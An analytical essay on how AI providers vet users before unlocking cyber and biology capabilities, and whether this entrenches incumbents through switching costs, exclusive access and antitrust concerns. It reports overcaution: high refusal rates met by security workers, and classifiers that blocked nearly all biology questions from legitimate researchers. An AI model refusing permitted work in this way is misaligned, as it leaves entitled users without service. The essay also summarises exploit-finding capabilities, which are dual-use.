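# Does safety vetting of AI users entrench the leading providers?

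## What providers check before granting access

In access verification, or vetting, an AI company checks who a customer is, what organisation is behind them and what they want to do before unlocking abilities that it withholds from other users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run such checks for cybersecurity and biology, and each decides for itself whom to trust. Both sell access to their models by subscription and through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

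Separate vetting by each provider (a company that trains a model and sells access to it) has raised a worry about competition. A customer that has been vetted once may not want to repeat the process, and may stay with a large provider for that reason rather than because its product is better. This would make the incumbents (providers that already hold a large share of the market) harder to displace, and with fewer real rivals, companies might face less pressure to be safe. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the checks involve.

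### Why providers block some requests by default

The same request can be innocent or harmful depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might type to patch a program or an intruder might type to break into one. Biology has the same difficulty. A laboratory making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. People in the field call such knowledge dual-use.

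Providers train the model to decline some of these requests and add classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen its inputs and outputs. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these transfers by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly go through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still went to the weaker model after the update, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

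Many security workers had also been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A better classifier blocks fewer harmless questions by mistake, but it cannot distinguish between two people who type the same dual-use request. To do that, the provider needs information about the person, which vetting collects.

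Providers also consider how directly a customer can use the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) places the greatest risk in direct access, where a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so. This is why both companies treat a firm's work on its own systems differently from its work for clients.

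### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme began as a free, application-based programme with a single level of access. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced this with three access tiers, each a level of permitted capability that a customer reaches after a given amount of vetting. It also extended the programme to Mythos, its strongest class of model for security work, which it had until then released only to a small group of organisations, at first through an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* come down to this:

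| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits (code that makes use of a vulnerability) | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
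| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, frequent key replacement, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team list plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None |

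An applicant attests that it has these controls. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access, the lowest tier, will also require phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will no longer let its users connect through long-lived API keys. For customers of Claude Console, Anthropic's developer platform, the two upper tiers already require API keys to be switched off. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government, and the applicant must specify what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

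The data retention rule may matter more to some customers than any of the paperwork. Many businesses buy AI services under zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept retention so that it can watch for misuse. For Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests. However, an organisation already exempt for those models can keep zero retention for its internal security work. Anthropic is also introducing a system that will let eligible customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud infrastructure.

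Approval covers one organisation account and does not transfer to another provider. A company with several organisation accounts must apply from each, and Anthropic counts a Claude account and a Claude Console account as separate organisations even if one company owns both. However, a customer can link more cloud accounts to the approved organisation, and add staff up to the cap, without a new application.

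An applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days and meanwhile keeps any lower tier it qualified for. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier, opening Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model and $10 million in credits for defensive work. It introduced the Daybreak name in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and split access into two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August.

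Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research, and it gives access to the models that OpenAI trains specially for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on an internal set of advanced requests, involving techniques such as chained exploits and login bypasses. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI picked requests from the dangerous end of the range, so the results are a poor guide to how much Blue helps with everyday defence. For offensive work, though, a customer with Blue seems hardly better off than one with no approval at all.

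The gap has since spread to general models. OpenAI now reduces refusals under Blue on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Only organisations can apply for Red, so an independent researcher cannot apply for fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, is open to individuals and includes the latest Mythos. Customers need a separate approval, in addition to Red, to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model.

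OpenAI checks individuals and organisations differently. Individuals must be 18 or over and show a government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, also runs a bank-style know-your-customer check on them, using signals such as the health of the applicant's device. For organisations, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then judges its eligibility and suitability itself. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, a Red customer must also enforce single sign-on, and by default the API for GPT-6 Cyber accepts traffic only from internet addresses OpenAI has approved. An organisation applies once for both the API and ChatGPT, which is more generous than Anthropic's rule. OpenAI warns that a commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access.

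Individuals must also have a physical security key, which plugs into a computer or taps against a phone and holds a login credential that cannot be copied. Passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager do not count. OpenAI announced in August that the rule would take effect on 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October to comply or lose access. Users who lose access over a lapse in account security must fix it, verify again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

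An applicant's location can rule them out. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its troubleshooting guide does not list countries. OpenAI tells applicants in unsupported regions only that it cannot approve them under its current requirements and that they can still use ChatGPT.

An applicant who fails an identity check can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and asked their owners to reapply under the current rules.

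### One testing firm, two applications

A penetration-testing firm with forty staff, hired to break into clients' systems with permission and report the holes, might want both Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, partly because the models have different strengths and partly in case it loses access to one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suddenly switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using them. A firm that relied on those two models alone would have lost them in the middle of a job.

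Here is what it has to do twice:

| Step | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | An owner or administrator applies from the account the firm will use | An administrator submits one application for API and ChatGPT |
| Show that the business is real | Legal name, address and registration number, plus identity details of the person applying | Business check through Persona, then OpenAI's own review |
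| Show that it does this work | An outside credential in the firm's name or, for a smaller firm, a set of documents about its testers and recent jobs | An account of its security capabilities and intended uses, with more on request |
| Get clearance for offensive work | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red, then GPT-6 Cyber separately |
| Get clearance for client work | A second application, for a "managed service" | Entry to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program |
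| Accept legal terms | Programme terms and a partner addendum | An addendum to the services contract |
| Configure access | A separate workspace with keys switched off and no more than 75 seats, administrators included | A separate project, single sign-on, listed internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

The row on client work matters most to such a firm because client work is its whole business. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only a customer's own systems, and Anthropic removes customers that serve clients without explicit permission. The firm can ask for that permission only once it has a tier, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. The firm's own staff must then run the model, and the client may see only finished work that those staff have reviewed. OpenAI likewise excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak approval. Firms that sell such services can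 instead apply to the partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Its participants include Accenture, IBM and PwC, as well as specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, so a forty-person firm might doubt its chances.

A firm applying to both OpenAI and Anthropic needs to prepare its registration papers, check its staff's backgrounds and set up well-managed laptops only once. But it must fill in forms, wait for a decision, configure its systems and review the legal terms separately for each provider. The legal review takes care because OpenAI's terms require the firm to report any material change to what it put on the form and to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the firm's access. The contract's usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Anthropic does not include approval by another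 AI provider among the proofs it lists for testing firms, so OpenAI's approval does not count there.

Approval in one field does not give access in another. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the company's biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also has a separate biology programme. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks an organisation to prove its identity, show that the applicant has authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The biology terms add duties that are not in the cyber form, including a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access to OpenAI immediately under the cyber terms and within 24 hours under the biology terms. A university that wanted access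 from both providers in both fields would have to apply to four programmes.

### Three claims inside one word

Entrenching an incumbent means making its position harder for rivals to erode for reasons other than its having a better or cheaper product. Five terms from economics help explain how vetting might do that.

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or access by changing provider. For the testing firm, it includes one column of the table above and the weeks in which the new provider's model still refuses its requests. Lock-in occurs when the switching cost is high enough to keep a customer that would otherwise leave. Multi-homing means using two or more providers at the same time. Once the firm has both approvals, it can move work between providers in an afternoon because it has already gone through the vetting and the wait that switching would require.

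A fixed compliance cost is a cost of meeting safety or legal duties that barely changes with the number of customers. Anthropic has to build its verification portal and train its classifiers whether a hundred or a hundred thousand firms apply. Foreclosure means harming rivals by denying them an input they need or giving them a worse version of it. The risk is greatest when the supplier also competes with its buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic do so to some extent, since both sell their own security tools while deciding which security companies may use their strongest models.

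People who say that vetting entrenches the leading providers may mean that it ties customers to a provider. That depends on how hard it is to switch, and it could be true even in a market of ten equal providers, each with its own captive customers. Evidence that most vetted customers use more than one provider, or that a second approval is quick once a firm has its papers in order, would count against it.

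People who say vetting entrenches the leading providers may instead mean that it shuts small providers out. In that case the customer's paperwork hardly matters. The burden falls on the provider, and a small one has fewer customers over which to spread the fixed cost of reviewers, monitoring and classifiers. This could happen even if every testing firm moved freely between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two leaders might compete hard with each other while no other provider could afford to compete with them.

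Entrenchment can also mean that vetting helps approved customers gain on their own rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Any harm would fall on security companies that the providers reject or delay. It would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, for instance if the favoured firms grew and spent more with them. The remedy would differ too, because an agreement between the two providers to honour each other's approvals would make it easier for customers to switch but wouldn't help a security firm that both had rejected.

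## The case that vetting entrenches the leading providers

Together, these claims form an argument that vetting can weaken safety. Some customers stay with their current provider, small providers struggle to offer the strongest capabilities, and approved customers and their provider's own products pull ahead of rivals that lack access. Business becomes concentrated in two or three companies. Customers who dislike one company's safety record then have fewer alternatives, so the companies have less reason to be careful.

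Any of these steps could fail. Later sections test whether customers stay with their provider, whether small providers lose out, and whether concentration weakens the pressure for safety. Critics have written most about the remaining step, the advantage that access gives to chosen customers and to the provider's own products. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Anthropic's Project Glasswing may break US antitrust law. Four Comcast employees object, in a paper published by Aspen Digital, to AI companies deciding alone who gets early access. Gaston Besanson models in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) how a provider could profit from reserving its best model for a few customers.

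None of them extends the argument to safety. Singh and Besanson stop at harm to competition, and the Comcast paper gives at least as much attention to infrastructure that goes undefended.

### Who was in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that finds and exploits software flaws, to look for weaknesses in their own systems. It named twelve launch organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

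This explains why the critics' numbers differ. Singh writes of a consortium of more than 40 companies, which looks like the size of the unnamed group alone. Besanson uses about 12, the size of the named group including Anthropic. The true figure was a little over 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, gives roughly 50 initial partners and announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its verification programme.

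Anthropic gave members early access and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so during the preview it was paying for much of the work that some of the world's richest companies did on their own code. Nobody outside the program could buy an equivalent model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), an empirical study of Glasswing, reports that Mythos Preview had substantially better cyber capabilities than any model other developers released in the period it covers. GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing.

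Singh complained that nobody could tell how Anthropic decided which firms counted as critical. Anthropic partly explained this in its June announcement, saying that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic and estimating that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense for reducing harm quickly, but it also favours firms that already have many users. A new browser with two million users would struggle to qualify however good its engineers were, while Apple, Google and Microsoft qualify because they already have most of the users. The rule can have this effect even if Anthropic didn't intend to favour incumbents.

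### The antitrust argument

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bars firms from making agreements that restrain trade. Singh sees two ways Glasswing could violate it.

Singh fears that 40 powerful firms sharing technical data and best practices in private may start to behave alike in ways that hurt everyone outside. The Department of Justice holds that exchanging information can be an antitrust violation in itself, even if no one fixes a price. In June Anthropic reported that each member was exchanging information and best practices with other partners, and the members include direct competitors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. But the exchanges that get companies into trouble usually concern prices, costs or output. Notes on how to triage a thousand bug reports are very different, and Anthropic had promised to publish what it learned within 90 days. The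 main risk seems to be that people who talk regularly might move on to other subjects.

She also argues that the members are jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which US courts can treat as illegal without weighing its effects. Google can secure its browser while its competitors wait, and when a similar model reaches the public, their products will be easier to attack than Google's. CrowdStrike gets the model while smaller security firms do not.

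The commercial half of Singh's argument is persuasive. By June the members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and a company outside the programme had no comparable tool for its own private code. The legal half is weaker, because Section 1 covers agreements, not decisions a company makes alone. Anthropic chose the members, and a seller picking its own customers is not a boycott. US law leaves sellers fairly free to do this. Singh's case would be much stronger with evidence that members helped decide who else got in. The closest evidence in the public record is Anthropic's remark that it expanded the programme after several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. That does not show that partners helped choose new members.

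Singh also suspects that safety was a pretext. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as possibly too dangerous, and when it released the model, the large-scale harms did not follow. The comparison with GPT-2 has held up poorly because the danger Glasswing responded to was real, whatever other purposes Glasswing served. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a computer. The maintainers have since patched these flaws.

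Her proposal is modest, given the talk of cartels. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it quickly issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A review of Glasswing could limit what members exchange and how long they have exclusive access to the model. It could also check that members use the model to make their systems safer and not to improve their products, but this would be hard to police because a safer browser is also a better product.

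### Private gatekeeping

The Comcast paper argues that a decision about access to a model, even a lawful one, becomes a public matter when the model can find holes in the software that everyone uses. It also argues that when companies make such decisions privately, the result can be "de facto market gatekeeping". It does not claim that anyone has broken the law.

They draw on the history of bug reporting. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws as soon as they found them, vendors sometimes denied the flaws existed, and both habits harmed users. From the late 1980s, coordination centres and later international standards settled who should be told about a flaw and when. They credit those rules with faster fixes, since researchers no longer risked being treated as attackers and vendors had time to respond. They say access to models like Mythos does not yet have such rules.

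The paper describes several dangers of this arrangement. No single company knows all the technology that critical services run on, so whole sectors may be left out by accident. Excluded firms cannot tell whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships", and over time they stop trusting the process. If one firm gets the capability and its competitor does not, on criteria nobody can see, customers may move to the favoured firm.

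The first of these happened. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it listed power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as industries that had not been well represented in the initial group. Comcast is a communications company, so the paper's argument served a commercial interest as well as a public one, but the gap was real. It lasted about eight weeks for whole sectors and longer for most individual firms.

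Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint that vetting is opaque. Its October rules list the documents each kind of applicant needs, and rejected applicants can reapply. The company still makes and enforces those rules itself, as OpenAI does with its own. Anthropic has also partly conceded the case for independent control, writing in April that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind. The Comcast paper's call for public eligibility rules overlaps with proposals for credentials that several providers would accept.

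Singh therefore worries that powerful firms are acting together, while the Comcast authors worry that one firm is acting alone. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on common criteria for access, they would answer the complaint about arbitrary private choices, but they would also give an antitrust lawyer a much clearer agreement to examine.

### Selling products built on a restricted model

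Some approved customers want to build things with the model and sell them, and here the provider is both their supplier and their competitor. Anthropic sorts such uses into three categories, each needing its own approval on top of a tier:

| What the firm sells | What its customers can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service, with the firm's own staff running the model | Receive finished work that staff have reviewed | Open |
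| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open at Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything more, such as typing their own prompts | Not yet available |

A start-up can sell a tool that uses Claude Mythos to scan a hospital's code and return a list of patches, but it cannot sell an assistant that the hospital's security team directs by typing requests, or a constrained product for offensive testing.

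Anthropic competes in the same market with Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. On 21 August it switched the scans to Mythos 5, effective immediately for customers on Enterprise plans. In the same announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was "coming soon" to partners' security tools and invited other builders to register their interest. If outside firms could not sell Mythos-based products until the October rules, Anthropic's was the only product on sale that used the model for about six and a half weeks, which is long enough to win some contracts.

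The rule on prompting is easier to defend. A user of Claude Security cannot prompt Mythos either. They pick a repository, the model scans it, and they receive findings with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. To work on the fix interactively, they get whichever models their organisation could already use. By Anthropic's own categories, Claude Security is a constrained product, so Anthropic is not using it to sell what it forbids others to sell. The safety reason also holds, because Anthropic has not vetted a start-up's customers.

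The main asymmetry is in the verification programme itself. An approved penetration tester can type prompts to Mythos through Anthropic's own console. Anthropic therefore sells steerable access, which it bars other firms from building into their products. Other firms can partly get around this, because the programme lets people use Defense Access and Red Team Access through third-party platforms that run on Claude. But each customer must first follow an enrolment link, create an account with Anthropic and pass its checks, so the platform gives Anthropic, its supplier, a list of these customers.

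Pricing may also entrench the leading providers. Anthropic bills Claude Security's Mythos scans as ordinary usage, with no separate charge for the product. A competitor building on the same model has to pay for its usage and charge customers extra to cover its own staff and software. Economists call such pricing a margin squeeze when a supplier uses it to push rivals out. There is no evidence that this is Anthropic's purpose, and a competitor with a better scanner, or a cheaper model for the routine parts, could still undercut Anthropic.

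A provider benefits less directly from the advantage it gives chosen customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch members of Glasswing, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. If their security improved faster than that of smaller cloud companies, they would probably attract more customers, some of whom would also buy Claude. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

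### Besanson's model

Besanson asks when a provider would profit from treating its competitors worse. In the model, a single provider sells access to its AI and also runs its own application, which competes with applications that other developers build on the same AI. How good an application seems to users depends partly on the developer's work and partly on the provider's service, such as its speed, its reliability and the amount of text the model can take in. α stands for the part that comes from the provider.

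The provider decides how good a service its competitors receive. If it cuts their service, some of their users move to its own application, and it earns a margin on each. But some developers quit or go elsewhere, and the provider loses what they were paying for access. It favours its own application when

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q

The left side measures the provider's gain from taking users, where m is the margin on its application, S is that application's market share, and s is a typical competitor's share. The right side measures the revenue the provider puts at risk, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a competitor takes part in the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the competitor gets. The temptation grows with the margin and shrinks when developers can easily leave.

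Vetting could affect η. If moving to another provider means new applications and weeks of waiting, fewer developers will leave over poor service, so the provider can treat them worse. In Besanson's two-stage version, the provider treats everyone equally until developers have built on its AI, then cuts their service as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to leave. The cut is deeper when switching costs are higher. Besanson is referring to the cost of rebuilding software, but having to get approved again would have the same effect.

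#### Tier gap and partner exclusivity

A provider can also withhold its best model altogether. Besanson measures this with two numbers. The tier gap is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public one, divided by the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public model scores 60, the tier gap is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Partner exclusivity is the fraction of the provider's paying customers who cannot use the restricted model.

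The gain from shutting rivals out rises with both the model's advantage over the alternatives and how tightly access to it is restricted, as long as neither is zero. A model harms competition only if it is both better than the alternatives and closed to rivals. Besanson therefore multiplies the two measures and proposes that regulators take notice when the product exceeds 0.2 and the provider has not been open about the arrangement.

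For Glasswing in April 2026 Besanson puts the tier gap between 0.25 and 0.40 in cybersecurity, comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.7, and partner exclusivity at 0.95:

- Low estimate: 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24
- High estimate: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Both exceed 0.2, but that is only one of four conditions that Besanson would require together before imposing duties on a provider. The others are that developers depend heavily on the provider's AI, that the provider competes with them across several products, and that switching is costly. Besanson scores Anthropic's own presence in cybersecurity applications at 0.30, below the 0.5 that the proposal requires. On these figures, Glasswing would not have faced the full set of duties even without an exception for safety. However, the score dates from before Anthropic put Mythos into Claude Security and would presumably be higher now.

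#### The safety exception

A restriction that profits the provider can still be good for everyone else. Besanson uses E for the expected damage from releasing the model to everyone, and G for the fraction of that damage the restriction prevents. The public gains E × G and loses the benefits of any competition the restriction prevents. If a model could help criminals shut down hospitals, and limiting it to vetted defenders prevents most of that harm, the restriction is worthwhile. If it prevents almost none, safety is only a pretext for the restriction.

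Outsiders cannot observe G, so Besanson proposes three conditions that a sincere programme should be able to meet, and judges that Glasswing met them in April. The judgement looks generous on two of the three:

| Condition | What Besanson credits | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the reason for the restriction in advance | Anthropic's published purpose for Glasswing | Little |
| Admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need | Google and Microsoft, as competitors in AI models, were members | Whole sectors were thinly represented, and Singh names OpenAI, Meta and Oracle as absent |
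| Publish a route to wider release, with technical conditions and regular review | Anthropic's commitment to broad release once safeguards allow | The April announcement gave no thresholds and no review dates |

On membership, admitting a couple of competitors is a much weaker test than admitting everyone with a comparable need, and by Besanson's own account Microsoft has no foundation model of its own. That leaves Google as the only clear competitor in models. Anthropic has since done better on release than it promised in April. It released the underlying model to the public in June as Fable 5, with dual-use cyber work blocked, and in October it let vetted individuals apply to use Mythos for defence.

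Besanson centres the estimate of Glasswing's net effect on public welfare on zero, with a range of $5 billion a year in either direction. Besanson describes such figures as illustrations, and this one does not show whether the effect is positive or negative.

### How much weight the model can bear

The main theoretical limit is that there is only one provider, which Besanson acknowledges, leaving a version with several for future work. The claim that the gains from withholding a model last as long as the provider keeps it back depends heavily on this assumption, because those gains end once someone else offers something similar. In June Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese models performing on cyber tasks like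 American ones released four to seven months earlier. By August OpenAI was offering vetted organisations a security model of its own, so a firm that Anthropic had turned down could at least apply there.

The proof that exclusivity pays also leaves out a cost. Besanson reasons that each additional customer the provider excludes loses ground to the provider's own application, and concludes that profit rises. The calculation does not subtract what that customer would have paid to use the restricted model. By this reasoning, the provider would earn the most by selling the model to nobody. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) going into Mythos Preview and $125 per million coming out, so it gave up revenue by restricting access. The proof assumes, without showing, that keeping rivals out was worth more than that revenue.

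Besanson acknowledges that several of the inputs are judgements, including the importance of the provider's service and the size of switching costs. The paper describes its exclusivity value of 0.95 as "observed", but that figure cannot have come from the paper's own definition. Besanson reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, so the excluded share was 0.9998 even if all of the roughly 50 initial partners are counted as having the model. After the June expansion to about 200 members, it was still 0.9993. Because the measure barely changed when the programme grew fourfold, it is not much use to a regulator judging whether access is widening.

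The definition also counts customers who have no use for the capability. A law firm that summarises contracts with Claude loses nothing if it is refused a tool for writing exploits, yet it counts as much as a security company. Counting only organisations that need the capability would be fairer, but it would not have made Glasswing look more open at first. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if only 200,000 do, a membership of 200 excludes 99.9% of them.

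Since October, security teams and individual researchers have been able to apply for Mythos for defensive work, which affects the estimate more than any choice of denominator. The product of tier gap and exclusivity falls to the 0.2 mark when exclusivity drops to 0.5 if the gap is 0.40, or to 0.8 if the gap is 0.25. Exclusivity now depends on how many applicants Anthropic refuses or keeps waiting. It could easily be under 0.5 for defence and well over 0.8 for the offensive testing of power grids, which needs Specialized Access.

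The tier gap is also problematic because it depends on the test used. Besanson scores OpenAI's at 0.15, but on OpenAI's own August test, 1.5% for the general model and 95.0% for the restricted one give a tier gap of 0.98. Besanson argues that the direction of the result holds under any reasonable choice of test. That may be so, but whether the gap exceeds a fixed trigger of 0.2 still depends on the test.

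Access has not widened steadily, either, and the shutdown that followed the US government's order in June affected users unequally. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. This is probably the year's most useful episode for critics. Early admission gave some firms an advantage that outlasted the public product, and a government order produced that advantage without any commercial motive on Anthropic's part.

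### What competition authorities have said

No competition authority seems to have taken a public position on Glasswing or on the verification programmes. The closest remarks are about cooperation between AI companies in general. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* supports the last step of the argument, that less competition leads to less safety, at least in its headline. It also reports a senior US official saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem. Singh notes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, including on emerging technologies and data sharing.

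American officials have been blunter about AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360 reports the administration's view in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Four consumers have meanwhile sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege an agreement to slow AI and base their complaint on the companies' own public statements. Their case does not depend on who gets access to which model.

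## The case that vetting does little to entrench them

Singh and Besanson compare restricted access with a market in which anyone can buy the same model. The opposing case is based on what providers were willing to sell. On this view, without vetting, they would refuse everyone or serve a closed list. Most customers never face a check, the providers that run checks compete on how easy it is to join, and a customer rejected by all of them can download a model and run it without anyone's permission.

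### What providers offer without vetting

When a provider worries about a capability, customers without approval tend to get very little of it, as with Fable 5's block on biology and Glasswing's closed list. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its general model Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. An application form widens access compared with refusals, closed lists and delays.

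A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) denied that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Under what it calls "democratized access", OpenAI sets criteria such as passing an identity check, and plans to automate them over time, so that small defenders can qualify as well as large ones. It was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams when Glasswing had about 50 members.

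The difference in method probably matters more to competition than the difference in numbers. Glasswing's selection rule favoured firms that already had many users, whereas an identity check only confirms that applicants are who they say they are, so a two-person company can pass it.

At the highest level of access, though, OpenAI follows its principle much less closely. The April statement limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, its security model at the time, to a vetted group, and said that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter controls. In November OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI has to choose these customers. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early participants, eight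 of them banks or investment firms such as Citi and BlackRock. It lists smaller security companies, including Socket and Trail of Bits, as grant recipients.

Identity checks also turn away people who lack the right documents, security key or country of residence, and OpenAI's support staff cannot explain a failed check. Automation makes refusals harder to contest, because an applicant cannot argue with a score as they could with a person, though OpenAI presents it as the remedy for arbitrary decisions. Access also seems to widen along political alliances. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes work with NATO's communications agency, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A hospital's security team in a country outside those alliances may have no program to apply to.

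These exclusions do harm, but they are weak evidence that vetting keeps customers from switching providers. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects has no tie to OpenAI and will look for another provider.

### Differential access

In 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, coined the term "differential access" for the argument for vetting over refusal. Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) describes it as tilting cybersecurity towards defence by shaping who gets advanced AI capabilities. Under this approach, developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, offer riskier ones to users they have checked, and deny the most dangerous by default, while still giving defenders priority.

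The reasoning depends on timing, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Fixes take time because a software maker must test each patch before releasing it, and the organisations that install it must test it again. If attackers and defenders get a strong model on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws while defenders are still testing patches. With a few months of earlier access, defenders can fix many of those flaws first. Researchers call the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer.

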